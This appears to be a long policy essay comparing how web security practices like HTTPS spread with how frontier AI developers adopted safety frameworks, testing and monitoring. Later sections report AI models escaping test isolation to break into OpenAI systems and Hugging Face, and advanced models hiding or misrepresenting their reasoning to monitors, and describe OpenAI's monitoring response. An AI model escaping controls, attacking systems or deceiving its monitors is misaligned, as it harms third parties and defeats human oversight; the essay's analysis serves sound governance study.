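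Suppose there are 100 companies, p is 0.02 a year and q is 0.4. The rate starts at 2% a year, so about two companies adopt in the first year. Once half have adopted, the rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22%, and the remaining 50 companies adopt at a pace of 11 a year. Once 90 have adopted, the rate is 38%, but only ten companies are left, so the pace drops to about four a year. The total number of adopters therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

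If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, in which the odds of adoption (the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not) grow by the same percentage every year. Two measurements determine this curve. HTTPS accounted for 39.5% of Firefox page loads in December 2015 and 81% in February 2020, so the odds rose from 0.65 to 4.26, or about 56% a year.

The curve predicts that HTTPS would reach 50% in November 2016. According to Threatpost, the share first passed 50% on a single day that October, and the two-week average passed it in January 2017. Other measurements allow further checks. *Progress Towards 100% HTTPS, June 2016* (Aas, 2016) gives two figures from the spring and summer of 2016, and EFF gives one for the end of 2017. Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* (2022) and ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, give figures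 for later years. The last column shows what a straight line through the same two starting points would predict.

| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Logistic curve | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2016 | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| June 2016 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| June 2017 | 58% | 56% | 55% |
| End of 2017 | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| November 2022 | 82% | 93% | Over 100% |
| Late 2025 | Around 80% | 98% | Over 100% |

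The logistic curve fits well until mid-2017, but the straight line fits almost as well, so the figures up to then provide little evidence on whether growth followed an S-curve. Gupta thought that HTTPS was following one, but he had only two measurements for each operating system, too few to show a bend.

After 2020 the logistic curve fits poorly because it keeps rising towards 100%, while the real share stayed at about 80%. A curve with a lower ceiling would fit better, but nobody in 2017 knew where that ceiling would be.

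Even a perfect fit would not show that websites were copying each other. Google tightened its rules as HTTPS spread, so the pressure on the remaining sites grew with the share that had already switched. In the equation, that pressure looks the same as imitation, even if no site owner ever looked at what another was doing. EFF credited the growth in 2016 to surveillance news, better servers, Let's Encrypt and nudges from industry, government and browsers. These all operated in the same months, so their separate effects can't be worked out from a single adoption curve.

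HTTPS use can rise without any site copying another. In 2025, Firefox 136 began trying an encrypted connection first for every user. Mozilla (2025) estimated from early data that this raised HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%.

A 1994 extension of the Bass model multiplies the adoption rate by a factor that depends on price changes and other variables, so it could account for outside events such as the arrival of free certificates or the Snowden leaks. But a researcher who can choose that factor freely can fit almost any history. A more basic problem, according to *Network-Based Marketing*, is that studies of this kind generally use total sales and assume that customers influence one another. Testing that assumption requires data on who knew about whose decision, and when.

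### Three pressures to become alike

In sociology, *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) describes three pressures (coercive, mimetic and normative) that make organisations in the same field grow alike, a tendency known as institutional isomorphism. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, gives the example of WNET, a public television station in New York. WNET depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, and it hired consultants who spread the same few models everywhere, so it ended up organised like any other broadcaster.

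Coercive pressure on an organisation comes from those it depends on. Certificate authorities came under this pressure in 2020, when seven of them dropped their opposition to shorter certificate lifetimes after Apple acted alone. DiMaggio and Powell expected the state and the professions to be the main sources of pressure to conform, but here it came from another company.

Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Google's app privacy labels are a likely example, because they shared the main weakness of Apple's, which was trusting developers to describe their own apps accurately. A shared flaw is usually better evidence of copying than a shared good design, which two companies can easily arrive at independently. But trusting developers was also the cheapest option, so Google might have chosen it anyway.

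Normative pressure comes from professionals who take shared standards with them from job to job. Former Google employees at Twitter, for example, wanted their new employer to build on Google's transparency report. But Twitter's report could also count as mimetic, since the company was following a rival. When one event fits both categories, the theory is more useful for describing what happened than predicting who will adopt next.

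### Early need and late respectability

Tolbert and Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil service rules, in many places without a law requiring them. A city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted early, which suggests that the first cities were solving problems of their own. Those characteristics did not predict late adoption. By then, people had come to expect a properly run city to have the rules.

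Transparency reports may have followed the same course. Google began reporting when it was in trouble over China and wanted Congress to change the law. By 2016, about a third of the companies Woolery and colleagues surveyed were reporting that they had received no national-security demands. Such companies may report this mainly because customers have come to expect it, although it is also good advertising.

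The pattern fits HTTPS less well. Large sites with logins had an obvious need for it, but many small sites followed because their hosting company turned encryption on for them or because Chrome began to warn their visitors, not because they wanted respectability.

A company that adopts a practice to look respectable has less reason to do it well. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization adopts a practice in name but its daily conduct stays the same. Diffusion research can easily miss decoupling, and Rogers admitted in 1983 that his field had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to what people did afterwards. For example, most of the platforms that EFF rated in 2019 endorsed the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation, but few did what the principles called for.

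Decoupling is harder when outsiders can check the practice. A browser detects on every visit whether a site supports HTTPS, and anyone could spot GoDaddy's violation from the dates on its certificates. A promise to notify users about government demands is much harder to check, because users the company fails to notify don't know there was a demand.

### Two studies of the same practices

Two studies compare several of these practices directly. New America looked at encrypted connections, two-factor login and transparency reports, and listed the most common ingredients of success:

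- a crisis, usually followed by a second one or a series of smaller ones
- a major company willing to go first
- campaigners who persist, for up to a decade
- some benefit to the company, such as a stronger case for changing the law
- scorecards
- politicians who apply public pressure
- technical standards
- tools that demonstrate the danger or make the practice easier to adopt

New America's own cases show that not every ingredient is necessary, since transparency reports spread without a common standard. The ingredients also don't guarantee that a practice will protect many people. Two-factor login had most of them, and many large companies offered it, but Gupta cites 2015 estimates that only about 6.5% of Google's users had turned it on. The figure at Dropbox was below 1%.

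Even a dramatic hack led few users to adopt two-factor login. In August 2012 Mat Honan, a journalist at Wired, described how hackers had taken over his online accounts and deleted his Google account. Nearly 250,000 Google users turned on two-factor login in the next two days. That was a large response to one article, but only about 0.04% of the 600 million users Google was later estimated to have.

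Gupta began with a different idea, from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, that a stubborn minority can set the standard for everyone. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans keep kosher, according to Taleb, yet almost all drinks sold in the United States are kosher. People who keep kosher refuse other drinks, while everyone else will drink either kind, so manufacturers find it simplest to make only kosher ones. Gupta wondered whether privacy standards could spread in the same way. He concluded that the companies that drove adoption were usually large or otherwise well placed, as Google was with its search engine and browser.

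The later fight over certificate lifetimes suggests that both ideas are partly right. Safari's users were a minority, but a certificate with a lifetime short enough for Safari also worked in every other browser, so website owners were in the same position as the drinks manufacturers. Safari's users were also too numerous for most businesses to turn away.

Gupta also made two predictions in 2017 that can now be checked. He expected extended-validation certificates, which require a check of the owner's legal identity, to become the dominant kind within a couple of years, and Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs, to spread in a similar way.

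He was wrong about extended validation. Extended-validation certificates made up only 5% of the total in January 2015, and authorities charged about $599 a year for one. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) puts Let's Encrypt's share of the certificate market at 64.1% in January 2026. Let's Encrypt doesn't issue extended-validation certificates, so they can't be the dominant kind. Chrome and Firefox also stopped showing the owner's name in the address bar in 2019, which removed much of the reason to pay for these certificates.

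Gupta expected Google's influence to spread both Certificate Transparency and extended validation. He was right only about Certificate Transparency, which Chrome now requires. Chrome rejected certificates without receipts showing they had been logged, but it never rejected a site for lacking extended validation. Certificate Transparency also took website owners almost no effort, because certificate authorities handled the logging.

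### Few companies and mostly successes

All these theories are hard to test on so few companies. Google went first in all three of New America's cases, so nobody can tell whether a practice needs Google to go first or whether another company could. It is also hard to separate imitation from a shared response to the same events. When dozens of companies published transparency reports after the Snowden leaks, some were probably copying rivals, but others would have published anyway because their own customers were worried.

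Another problem is that studies of how security practices spread tend to choose practices that succeeded. Rogers lists this "pro-innovation bias" among the main criticisms of diffusion research. If failed practices also had crises, campaigners and a famous first mover, those factors explain less than they seem to. Gupta does include one practice that stayed rare, the anonymous browsing tool Tor, which loaded pages three to four times more slowly than other browsers and accounted for less than 1% of desktop browsing.

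*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) gives more cases of slow adoption by comparing HTTPS with other improvements to the internet.

| Improvement | What it does | Introduced | Adoption by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPv6 | Replaces the internet's older addressing system | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Lets computers check that a website's address is genuine | 2005 | Under 10% |
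| RPKI | Helps networks reject false routes for internet traffic | | Recently reached 50% |

All three worked technically, so the delay needs another explanation. One explanation comes from a cost-benefit model by Ozment and Schechter, which *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) applies to standards for detecting forged email. In the model, a protocol spreads widely only if each adopter gains more than it gives up, and the gain often depends on how many others have adopted.

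Suppose a protocol costs a company 6 and brings it a benefit of 1, plus 10 times the share of other companies that use it. The first company to adopt loses 5. Once more than half have adopted, every remaining company gains by joining, but adoption may never reach half. Penalising companies that stay out can get adoption started, and so can cutting the cost below 1, so that even the first adopter gains.

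HTTPS had an easier start than DNSSEC because browsers already supported it. A site that adopted HTTPS protected its own visitors immediately, even if no other site had done the same. Let's Encrypt could therefore remove a site's main obstacles to adoption without persuading other sites to adopt it first.

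## Have AI developers' safety practices spread in the same way?

Safety practices have spread quickly among a few large American AI developers and much less beyond them. By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks, reported safety tests for new models and let outsiders test those models. The leading Chinese developers and France's Mistral had done very little of this by June 2026. The frameworks have spread better than the promises in them, since all four companies have weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

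### Who adopted which practice

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a report on the model's risks. The card described tests by an outside evaluation group, now the nonprofit METR. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

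At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks by February 2025. Four more signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve frameworks that developers had published. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that still had no framework in late 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

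The table combines the dates of first publication with evidence from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026. The last four developers in the table release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Developer | First framework | Dangerous-capability tests reported for its flagship model | Outside testing before release | Bounty for flaws in model behaviour |
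| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Detailed | UK AI Security Institute | Private; up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Detailed | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research and others | Biological risks only, April to June 2026; $25,000 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Detailed | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Open; up to $20,000 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Detailed | Apollo Research, Irregular and others | Privacy and security flaws only |
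| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Patchy | None specified | Excluded from its bounty |
| Z.ai | None | Little or nothing | None | None found |
| Alibaba | None | Little or nothing | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None | Little or nothing | None found | None found |
| Mistral | None | Little or nothing | None found | None found |

Safety frameworks spread faster than transparency reports initially did. About ten companies were reporting on government requests three years after Google started doing so, while twelve developers had frameworks little more than two years after Anthropic published its own. But the developers had publicly promised to publish frameworks by a deadline, and several did so just as it arrived.

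OpenAI's framework came only three months after Anthropic's. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who helped develop the idea of such policies recalls working with METR in 2023 to design and pitch them. Although the timing suggests imitation, both companies could have been responding to the same pitch.

The Chinese developers are harder to class as holdouts. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute, and Chinese law already requires security assessments before a public launch. The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies under such rules may have less reason to make voluntary promises. Mistral and Z.ai are more clearly holdouts, because both promised a framework at Seoul.

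Outside testing also varies in depth. OpenAI gave testers two to three weeks with its models, including versions it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. But the testers finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards report about the tests, and Google DeepMind publishes its own summary. None of the nine developers reported an independent review of its internal safety tests.

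### A race to the top?

Anthropic hoped publishing its policy would encourage a "race to the top", according to the news article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. EFF had used the same phrase for its first scorecard in 2011. Anthropic (2026) also says risk governance should be "exportable", meaning other developers could adopt it. The policy had an internal purpose too, since engineers have a strong reason to finish safeguards if their company may not train a more capable model until those safeguards are ready.

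Rival AI developers published similar safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies have many elements in common, including plans for oversight and updates. Critics reply that developers copied the documents without accepting the constraints such policies are meant to impose.

The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* support the critics. The median framework scores about 18%. A developer that adopted every leading practice already used by at least one peer would score 54%, three times the median. If developers were racing to the top, they should have been copying these practices from each other. The study also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, which makes decoupling hard to detect.

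### What two frameworks commit to

| | Anthropic's policy (2026) | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main dangers with thresholds | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by the model; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself |
| Main duty | Publish a risk report every three to six months explaining decisions to continue | Don't release a "High" model until safeguards are sufficient; protect a "Critical" one during development too |
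| Oversight | A responsible scaling officer and outside reviews of risk reports | An internal advisory group, whose advice leaders can reject; a board committee |
| If rivals take fewer precautions | A pause depends partly on what they do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model as Critical if it can break into well-protected systems without human guidance, and requires safeguards for such a model even if OpenAI never releases it. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, though a separate compliance document covers it. OpenAI's rule may be less strict than this comparison suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out its response in August 2026, when one of its models appeared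 to reach the threshold.

### Promises that developers weakened

Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pause unilaterally if continuing would be dangerous. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0, which replaced this commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. Anthropic said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Published company policies* shows four further versions by July. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

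In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning its earlier commitments. He reports the company's reasoning that blindly following the old rule would not make the world safer while rivals pressed ahead. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, defends the change on balance in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argues that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

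OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board", but OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors since April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Both companies probably made these changes because a developer that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages while its rivals catch up.

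### Ideas borrowed from security

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues proposed that AI developers publish regular reports like those of social media companies. Outsiders would decide what the reports covered so that readers could compare them. Some of the same researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which asks developers to submit such reports. The share of contacted companies that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

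*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a centre to pass each report to every developer affected. The centre would help because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on others.

AI developers have been more willing to pay researchers for finding flaws than to let them publish their findings. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", one method of getting round a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, though they may say that the programme exists. OpenAI's 2026 bounty also required a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts and findings. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects advance notice.

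Secrecy is easier to defend for AI developers than it was for the drone maker DJI, because a published jailbreak might help someone get instructions for a biological weapon, and the developer may not be able to fix it quickly. But if the finder can never share the jailbreak, other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it. Sharing jailbreaks through a private channel between developers would address both concerns.

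The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could provide one. So far, it has issued guidance on what a safety framework should contain and helped to pay for research. It part-funded and coordinated a controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work relevant to biological threats. The comparison group had only the internet. Sharing this work was useful because none of the nine developers reported such a trial for the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute assessed. But the Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent of the CA/Browser Forum's browser makers, which can reject a member's product.

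### What the ratings show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 items, such as whether they disclose their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The project's website gives the latest average as 41.

The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers made several items harder and added four companies, which all scored 32 or less. Without those four, the average would be just under 50. Even so, Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral fell 37 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because those customers ask more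 questions before they buy.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety more broadly. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights. Each developer's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale where an A is 4.

| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
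| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta improved. OpenAI may not have declined, since the institute reports its grade as a C+ in the text and a C in the table. The experts relied mostly on what companies disclosed and could not verify it. A few indicators also measure agreement or cooperation more than safety, including whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

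The two indexes can give opposite results. Meta lost almost half its points in the transparency index but rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index. IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest score ever, without having a safety framework. Developers of open-weight models were more transparent on average than other developers, but *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in December in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

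Therefore, no single score can show whether safety practices are spreading. It's also hard to show that either index caused an improvement, as with EFF's stars.

### Law arrived within two years

The European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September, two years after the first safety framework appeared. By contrast, transparency reports on government requests have existed since 2010, but Ross found that laws still seldom require them.

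Signing the EU code is optional, but it's a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code asks developers to let qualified outsiders test their models, with some exceptions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, for each new frontier model, a transparency report. The report must describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to use any. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028.

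These rules have already changed what developers publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the code's four main dangers, including harmful manipulation, which its older framework doesn't track. Anthropic's compliance framework covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Frameworks published since 2025 are therefore weaker evidence of what developers do voluntarily.

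Testing before release is also becoming less voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law.

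### Was the Hugging Face break-in a turning point?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

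OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A second event makes the effects of the break-in hard to isolate. On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for the company's changes.

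| What happened | When | Likely role of the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the option of a coordinated slowdown | June | None; it came first |
| OpenAI stops its models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the break-in | Direct cause |
| More than 1,100 AI company employees sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | Unclear |
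| OpenAI requires monitoring of Astra whenever it uses tools | 7 August | Small; Astra's abilities were the trigger |
| OpenAI announces wider monitoring of training and tests | 18 August | Probably the main cause |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | 18 August | Partial; its rules for Critical models were already incomplete |
| Anthropic says its own models breached real systems during tests | August | Probably prompted the disclosure |
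| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law | November | Unclear |

OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is plausible for the framework, which needed revising anyway, but less so for the monitoring, because it closed the gap that the break-in had exposed.

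The new monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Software checks the model's internal activity as the model works and passes suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which makes it sound larger because much of OpenAI's computing power goes to other work.

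Not all the news about OpenAI pointed towards greater caution. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The break-in had its clearest effects at OpenAI, where it had caused embarrassment and exposed the company's systems to damage. Similarly, after Snowden's leaks, companies first encrypted the services they controlled. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that one company's admission can lead another to look for similar problems or report them. It is less clear whether rivals have accepted comparable monitoring costs.

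Pressure for common rules began before July and grew afterward. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to support a slowdown only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. Under Amodei's November plan, the US government would instead require risk assessments and outside testing, and could block risky training. Such a law would make Anthropic's American rivals follow the same rules, which would partly remove the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its own pledge.

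## Where does the comparison with frontier AI fail?

The history of web security is a reasonable guide to whether AI developers will publish documents and share cheap tools, but a much poorer guide to whether they will hold back a dangerous model. Holding back a model costs more, mostly benefits other people, and is hard for outsiders to check.

### Safety work can cost a developer its lead

By 2019 HTTPS cost a typical site almost nothing, and the site worked as before. Safety work on an AI model, by contrast, takes staff and computing power, and it may delay the model or make it less useful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, argues that delay is especially damaging if the first company to release a product gains customers, data and scarce researchers before its rivals.

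Developers sometimes accept delays. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work, and that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Being first may also matter less than developers think. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies entering a market later often do better, partly because they can learn from the leader. A reputation for safety also has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that almost every time, those companies became more interested in the practice after a few people did so. But as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has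 a company to promote, and a rival can show interest in a practice without spending much on it.

HTTPS is therefore a misleading precedent for expensive safety work. End-to-end encryption on Messenger is a closer one, because it was costly for Meta and took seven years to become the default.

### Much of the harm falls on outsiders

A bakery that adopts HTTPS protects its own customers, who might otherwise shop elsewhere. But if someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers.

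Askell and colleagues compare unsafe AI to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Buyers have less reason to pay for pedestrians' safety than for their own. The threat of lawsuits can correct this only up to a point. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most about a tenth of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the rest.

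Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to take proper care. The table shows what the first one gains.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes care | 6 | 0 |
| Cuts corners | 8 | 2 |

The first developer gets 2 more by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had taken care.

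If fines or lost customers reduce the 8 to 5, and the rival takes care with probability p, taking care yields 6p on average and cutting corners yields 5p + 2(1 − p). Taking care is then better if p is more than two-thirds. If a careful developer with a careless rival also loses less, so that the 0 becomes 1, p only needs to be more than one-half.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation easier: trust that the rival will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a bad result if neither cooperates. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish a rival's carelessness later, but this helps less if a single advance could put one company far ahead.

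A site adopting HTTPS needed almost none of this. The contrast is not absolute, because criminals can use a hacked server to attack strangers, and AI accidents can hurt the developer too, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Employees and managers also care about more than profit. But the larger the possible harm to outsiders, the less we can infer from the spread of HTTPS about what developers will do voluntarily.

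### No test shows that a model is safe

A browser checks a site's certificate automatically on every visit, but no comparable check exists for an AI model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the things people might ask it. Askell and colleagues also note that even specialists don't fully understand why these models make the decisions they do.

The models can also make testing harder. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

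Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a developer has crossed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company crosses it when overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it.

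Cotra relied on an investigation by her colleagues at METR, in which she took no part. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well below and well above the threshold.

When GoDaddy issued certificates that lasted too long, anyone could confirm it by comparing each certificate's start and expiry dates. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check its conclusions this way. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

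But a rule can be useful without proving that a model is safe, just as HTTPS is useful without proving that a shop is honest. Outsiders can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic had begun doing so by November. This access would give outsiders far more information than a scorecard based on public documents, though the redactions suggest that the public may see little of that information.

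### Who could do what browsers do?

Certificate authorities follow shared rules because browser makers can reject their certificates. No company has that power over AI developers, but several kinds of organisation could withhold something developers need.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers | Computing power | Some build competing models, so refusing a rival could be an antitrust problem |
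| Chip makers | The newest chips | They would lose sales, and chips already sold would keep working |
| Large customers | Contracts | They can't easily judge safety, and they don't buy models kept inside the developer |
| Governments | Permission to train or release a model | Laws are slow, and developers may move abroad |

Askell and colleagues suggest early access to new computing power as a reward for responsible conduct. A cloud provider or chip maker could offer this, but would need a way to tell which developers had earned it. A bank or hospital could more easily refuse to buy a model that has no outside test report. That would put pressure on developers that sell to businesses, but much less on those that give their models away.

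Governments are the most plausible candidates to enforce safety practices in frontier AI. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also benefit from being first, but regulation and liability help keep their safety standards from collapsing. They add that the American nuclear industry's scheme is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can back the nuclear scheme with sanctions. Browser makers play a similar role in the CA/Browser Forum.

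Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to be suspicious of rules it writes for its rivals, but a weaker objection to Amodei's request that governments require outside evaluators, since that rule would bind Anthropic too.

### One careless developer may be enough

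A site that stays on plain HTTP mainly endangers its own visitors, so if 95% of sites encrypt, most people get most of the benefit. But one careless developer with a sufficiently dangerous AI model could harm people everywhere, no matter how careful the others were.

Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of following a safety rule, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten follow it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For that to reach 95%, each developer would need about a 99.5% chance of following the rule.

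Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same news, face some of the same laws and watch each other. If one cuts corners, the others may feel they have to follow. If each developer still has a 95% chance of complying, this dependence raises the chance that all ten comply, up to a maximum of 95%, but it also raises the chance that many fail at once.

Developers also differ in reliability. If nine each have a 99% chance of complying and the tenth has a 50% chance, all ten will comply only about 46% of the time, again assuming independence. Making the nine certain to comply would raise this only to 50%, so most of the effort should go into the tenth.

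A developer can break a rule without causing a disaster. A careless developer's model may be too weak to do much damage, and Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. How much protection this gives depends on how far the careless developers are behind the careful ones.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap may be wider on tests that developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

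Even ten months is not long to prepare, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the leading companies add safeguards against a dangerous ability but open-weight developers do not, the safeguards may only delay the danger.

Some open-weight developers do take precautions, so they can't all be treated as simple holdouts. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights, though someone with the weights might be able to train the ability back in.

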